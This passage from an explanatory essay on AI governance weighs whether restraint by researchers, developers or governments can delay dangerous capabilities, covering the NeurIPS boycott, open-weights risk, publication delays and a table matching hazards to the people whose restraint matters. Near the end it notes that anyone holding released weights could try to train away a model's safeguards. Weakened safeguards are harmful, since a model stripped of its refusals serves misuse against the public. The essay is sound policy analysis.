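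Supporters can reply that funders, employers and conferences could apply the ban, so it need not depend on individual promises. An idea that works in a small model also still needs a test at scale, where inspectors could see the chips. That would leave far fewer people to monitor closely. But someone could still publish a small-scale result that a hidden project could then use.

The Chinese boycott that followed NeurIPS's sanctions rule shows how a large field can act together. Two Chinese scientific bodies could change how much a NeurIPS paper was worth to researchers, so thousands of researchers did not have to negotiate with each other. NeurIPS changed the rule's text within the week.

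But the boycott concerned where to publish. A researcher could comply by sending the same paper to another conference, with little effect on the research. The boycott also involved one country's institutions opposing an international conference, while a restriction on algorithms would need institutions in rival countries to cooperate. The boycott is good evidence that incentives can influence the wider field, but not that they could stop people from pursuing a valuable idea.

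### The case against restraint

Some people think slowing down is itself dangerous, because it would delay treatments and economic gains and could let a less careful government or company take the lead. The strength of the argument that China would take the lead depends on how quickly followers could advance on their own, which nobody has measured directly. The argument about delayed benefits applies even to a pause that everyone joins, and its strength depends on what the pause would prevent.

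Others favour openness because it spreads power and lets outsiders find faults. If only five companies can examine the strongest models, everyone else has to trust them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for measuring the marginal risk of releasing a model, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models and existing tools such as web search. At the time, they found too little evidence to measure that risk for several kinds of misuse.

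This is a sound test, and the result can change as models improve. Openness helps defenders when they can find and fix a fault faster than attackers can exploit it, as with much ordinary software. It helps less when the fix takes years or the release gives attackers a rare skill. People who favour openness can accept restraint on a particular model without wanting to close the whole field. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

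A government might also permit publication but delay it. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies held each new model for another six months before releasing it. Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer for models to learn from, so the gap between American and Chinese companies might change little. The delay would give testers more time, but capabilities inside the American companies would keep growing at the same pace.

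### How the answer changes with the hazard

Whose restraint matters depends on which action would cause the harm. The table covers three actions and assumes that the people named for each one hold back.

| Action | Whose restraint matters most | Delay if they hold back | How visible a breach is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | Frontier developers and close followers, or their suppliers | Months, perhaps more than a year | Fairly visible, through chips and power use |
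| Publishing a method | Everyone who knows the method | Until someone else finds it | Obvious once published, but private sharing is hard to see |
| Modifying released weights | The original developer, before release | Until another developer releases a similar model | Hard to see on private computers |

Training a frontier model needs so many chips that a few organisations can delay it, and the wider field can do little to stop them. Hazards from using a model inside the company call for earlier restraint than hazards from customers misusing it. If a model could help build its own successor, the company could still use it that way while postponing its public release. Amodei's waiting period addresses this case, but an inspector would have to distinguish research that improves safety from research that improves capability, and some work does both.

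For a method, the people who know it are the ones whose restraint matters, whatever layer they belong to. They could be two students or a team at a frontier developer. Their silence achieves little if many others are close to the same idea. If ten other groups each have a 5 percent chance of finding the method in any month, one of them will find it after about two and a half months on average. With only one such group, the average wait is 20 months.

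Announcing a result can help other laboratories find the method sooner, even if the method itself is withheld. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because laboratories may put much more effort into an idea once they know it works. Researchers who want to delay a dangerous method may therefore have to keep the result secret too. This prevents colleagues from checking the result or preparing a defence, so secrecy is easier to justify for an attack that nobody can yet prevent than for one with a ready fix.

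When a developer releases a model's weights, only that developer's restraint could have helped, and only for a short time before the weights were posted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) records that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights for anyone to download on 27 July. During those 11 days, Moonshot alone could still have kept the weights private.

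After that, anyone with suitable hardware could try to train away the model's safeguards. If 1,000 groups could do it and each had an independent 99 percent chance of refraining, the chance that all of them refrained would be about 1 in 23,000. Sites that host models could refuse to carry the modified versions, and cloud companies could refuse to run them, but this wouldn't stop people who already had the weights and their own chips.
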